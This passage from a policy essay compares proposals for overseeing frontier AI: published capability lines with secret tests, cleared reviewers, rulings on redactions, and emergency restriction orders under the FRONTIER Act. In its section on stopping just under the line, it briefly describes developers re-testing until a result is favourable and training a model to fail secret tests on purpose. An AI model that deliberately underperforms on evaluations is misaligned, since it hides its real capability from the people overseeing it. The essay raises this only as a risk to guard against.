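Readers can also check whether the Board is consistent. It has committed itself to caution under uncertainty, so the developer of Model X can complain if the Board gives a rival's model the benefit of the doubt next year. The reviewers can already check Dunne's complaint about timing by reading the test plan, and so can everyone else if the Board publishes it without the tasks. The Board published a fingerprint of the plan before March. If the plan excludes trials with the safeguards on, Aldous, Brandt and Costa followed a rule they had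 already made. Otherwise, Dunne has a strong point.

Anyone can debate the value judgement without clearance. A vaccine researcher can tell the Board what harm a delay of several months would do. Someone who cares less about delay can argue that the line should be 12 points.

Outsiders who can't read the Board's tasks can't check how well they represent the danger, so they can't judge whether the 15-point line is far too strict or far too lax. The tasks stand in for separate stages of the work. Suppose a real attempt took five stages, each as hard as these tasks, and success at one stage didn't affect success at the next. A novice's chance of completing all five would be 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 0.03%, without the model and 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%, with it. The model would add only about one percentage point to the chance of success, but it would make success 32 times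 as likely.

Similarly, an outsider can calculate that the gain would drop to about 13 points if the graders had wrongly passed four of the 24 successful novices, but only the reviewers can check the novices' answers to see whether that happened.

### A published line with secret tests

Existing proposals for American frontier AI policy supply different parts of this scheme. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, sets a test for the White House's unpublished framework. A developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to say:

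1. what makes a model covered
2. how long a review can last, and what happens when time runs out
3. who decides on early access, and by what criteria
4. how a developer can contest a decision
5. what the public will learn, and when

She wants every review to end in one of five outcomes, ranging from permission to proceed to a restriction under a named legal power, with a written rationale tied to published standards. She would let officials classify technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review.

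De Mooy models her proposal on export control. For decades the government published the length of encryption key, in bits, at which its export rules applied, but kept its assessment methods classified. A company could tell from its own product whether the rules covered it. She suggests that officials publish an equivalent threshold for AI and keep their detailed tests secret.

I think the analogy is right about what can be public, but it makes the problem look easier than it is. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so key length closely tracks the difficulty of codebreaking, and anyone can read it off the product. AI has no such number, and De Mooy herself calls the nearest thing, computing power, a screen rather than a definition of risk. Developers can structure training to stay under a computing threshold, better algorithms erode it, and further training that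 uses little computing power can change what a model is able to do without crossing it. A capability line tracks the danger more closely, but someone has to test the model against it, and the test may be the hazardous part. So a published AI line, unlike a published key length, needs trustworthy reviewers.

### Who would read the full file

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the reviewers. Under the June executive order, the director of the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend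 on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision. The paper also proposes that the government's standards institute publish criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access.

This supplies good cleared reviewers who would be independent of the developers. They would be much less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which also sponsors the centres. Adding a reviewer chosen by Congress would help.

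OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the same day as the executive order, gives the main role to CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) contrasts this choice of a civilian agency with the White House's choice of the NSA. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and how it responded to them. This comes close to giving companies a duty to answer objections, which they otherwise lack.

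In a critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that the developer would write its own transparency reports and choose what to cut from them. OpenAI's proposed annual audit would test whether the company followed its own framework, but not whether the report was complete or the cuts were fair. Khan wants each report to have fixed contents, a regulator to hold a confidential unredacted copy, and someone to rule on disputed cuts. She also questions the need for private auditors, since there are only about five frontier developers and government staff could assess them directly and might be harder to capture.

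### What Congress has drafted

Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June, comes closest to ordinary rule-making. It would let the Commerce Department issue regulations on risk thresholds and test methods after public comment. The Administrative Procedure Act would apply, so Commerce would have to publish a rationale that a court could review. Independent organisations licensed by the government would audit the largest developers twice a year with access to unredacted material, and would have to report any serious limit on that access.

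The draft also defines acceptable risk. A developer's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Reviewers can judge a line against this goal, though it is rather loose. The power to make these regulations would expire after three years.

In July the sponsors turned one part of the draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) meets two of Khan's demands. A developer that redacts a report on a model must send the government the full text. If a federal or state official challenges a redaction in an outside assessment as too broad, a Commerce official must rule on it within 30 days and may read the original privately. Journalists and rival scientists couldn't ask for a ruling, and the bill exempts the assessments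 from freedom-of-information requests, so members of the public would have to persuade an official to ask for a ruling on their behalf.

The bill covers capability lines in less detail than the June draft did. Its own thresholds are based on computing power, revenue and spending. Commerce may raise them but not lower them, and must publish its reasoning at least every two years. Developers would still set their own capability lines, but their frameworks would have to meet minimum requirements.

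| | Parts of the scheme it supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| De Mooy | Public threshold, written rationale for each outcome, narrow grounds for withholding | No public measure of AI is as exact as key length |
| Federation of American Scientists | Cleared reviewers, published criteria for early access | The reviewers rely on the Defense Department |
| OpenAI | Published findings and a public response to them | The developer chooses the redactions |
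| Obernolte and Trahan | Thresholds by public rule-making, licensed reviewers, a stated goal | The rule-making power expires after three years |
| Obernolte | Full text for the government, rulings on redactions, written reasons for urgent orders | Only officials can challenge a redaction |

Neither De Mooy's standards nor the FRONTIER Act includes fingerprints or signed votes. The bill gives decisions to single officials rather than to a panel that votes, but it requires the Secretary of Commerce to consult an Under Secretary for AI Security before restricting a model. If the Under Secretary disagreed, publishing that advice would serve much the same purpose as a dissent.

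It may be some time before any of this happens. Legislators introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### Harmless facts that add up

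Security officials often worry, rightly, that an attacker could combine several harmless facts into a harmful one. If the Board published its total one year, the success rate for each task the next, and a list of what its safeguards cover the year after, a patient reader could work out which part of the job a model helps with most.

For that reason the Board's statement gives only totals. Someone should also check each new statement against all the earlier ones. The reviewers could give a capable model the published statements in a secure setting to test whether it can reconstruct anything withheld.

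The argument also needs a limit, because any fact might be dangerous in combination with some other fact. An official who relies on the argument should have to tell the cleared reviewers which combination is dangerous. If the official can't name one, the fact should be published.

### Stopping just under the line

If developers know that the line is at 15 points, they may aim for 14. This is a problem with a computing threshold, since a developer can count its operations and stop just below it. But a capability line is partly meant to get developers to build less dangerous models, and a model that truly gives a gain of 14 points is less dangerous than one that gives 20.

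A developer would also find it hard to keep a model just under the 15-point limit. In a trial with 60 people in each group, a model with a true gain of 14 points would score 15 or more over 40% of the time. To be about 95% sure of scoring below 15, the model's true gain could be no more than two or three points.

The same noise creates a worse temptation, which is to keep testing until the result is favourable. A model with a true gain of 20 points has roughly a one in four chance of scoring below 15 in a single trial, and a better than even chance of doing so at least once in three trials. The Board therefore has to count every trial, register each one before it starts and pay for them itself if it can. It also needs to keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly, so nobody can train a model to fail them on purpose.

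Keeping the line itself secret would help less than it seems, because large developers would still learn roughly where it is from repeated tests.

### Captured reviewers

Reviewers can come to share the interests of the people they review. Khan raises the familiar problem that auditors are paid by the companies they audit. The FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers hire their own licensed reviewers, but the government would first have to find those reviewers independent of the industry. Congressional auditors would also report on their independence every year. A reviewer could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But the bill would also protect reviewers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence would be the main penalty they face, and an official would have to be willing to revoke it.

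It would be better if the regulator assigned reviewers in rotation and paid them from a common fund. The June draft already lets the government collect fees from large developers, and those fees could supply the money. Reviewers could still have conflicts of interest, because much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies, and most people qualified to read the full file have worked for one or might want to. If panel members sign their verdicts, readers can at least see where each of them used to work. A developer would also have little reason to object to a rival's former employee on the panel if one of its own former employees is there too.

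Khan argues that companies that help write the test also help decide what counts as dangerous, even if every reviewer is honest. The Board can take their advice, but it should publicly name the companies that advised it and write the final test itself.

### Empty summaries

An agency could fill in every heading of the public statement and still tell readers nothing. For example, it could write "Testing indicated elevated capability in a sensitive domain," which is probably true of every frontier model. That sentence isn't a reason, because no finding could make it wrong. Readers of a good statement should be able to name a finding that would make the decision wrong. For the Board's decision, that finding would be a larger trial with a best estimate below 15 points.

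Fixed headings and numbers help, but the best protection is to also ask the reviewers whether the full file would surprise a reader of the public statement. If it would, the reviewers can say so publicly without revealing what the surprise is.

### Decisions that can't wait

The Board would set its line months before any emergency, so there would be time to run its trial, convene three reviewers and write a dissent, which nobody could do in an afternoon. The Board would already have published its measure, its threshold and which kind of mistake it would rather make, so an urgent order would only have to explain why a particular model seems to be over the line.

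Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* includes a warning from their colleague Theo Bearman that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. A regulator therefore needs a rule for planned reviews that don't finish on time. OpenAI would let the developer release its model without penalty. De Mooy would also make release the default, unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. Khan suggests a limited extension instead, because OpenAI's rule weakens the check most when evaluators are busiest. I would allow an extension because officials can shorten a delay but can't undo a release. I would limit it to one, with a published reason, because repeated extensions would amount to a ban that nobody had to defend.

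The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed plan for emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could immediately restrict a model that seemed to pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would have to describe the source of the risk, the preliminary basis for acting and what would end the restriction. Congress would get a copy within three days. The developer could demand a hearing and see all the information the Secretary relied on. The order would lapse within 45 days unless the Secretary issued a final one with a written statement of the facts and main reasons. Courts could review whether the final order was arbitrary or capricious. No official, including the president, could restrict a model on this ground in any other way.

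Under these rules, Anthropic would have received far more explanation in June than it did, but the public might still have had to wait. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. The restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, so the first official account could have come out on the day they ended. The bill could fix this by requiring a short public notice within, say, three days. The notice could name the model, the kind of harm and the order's expiry date without describing the weakness.
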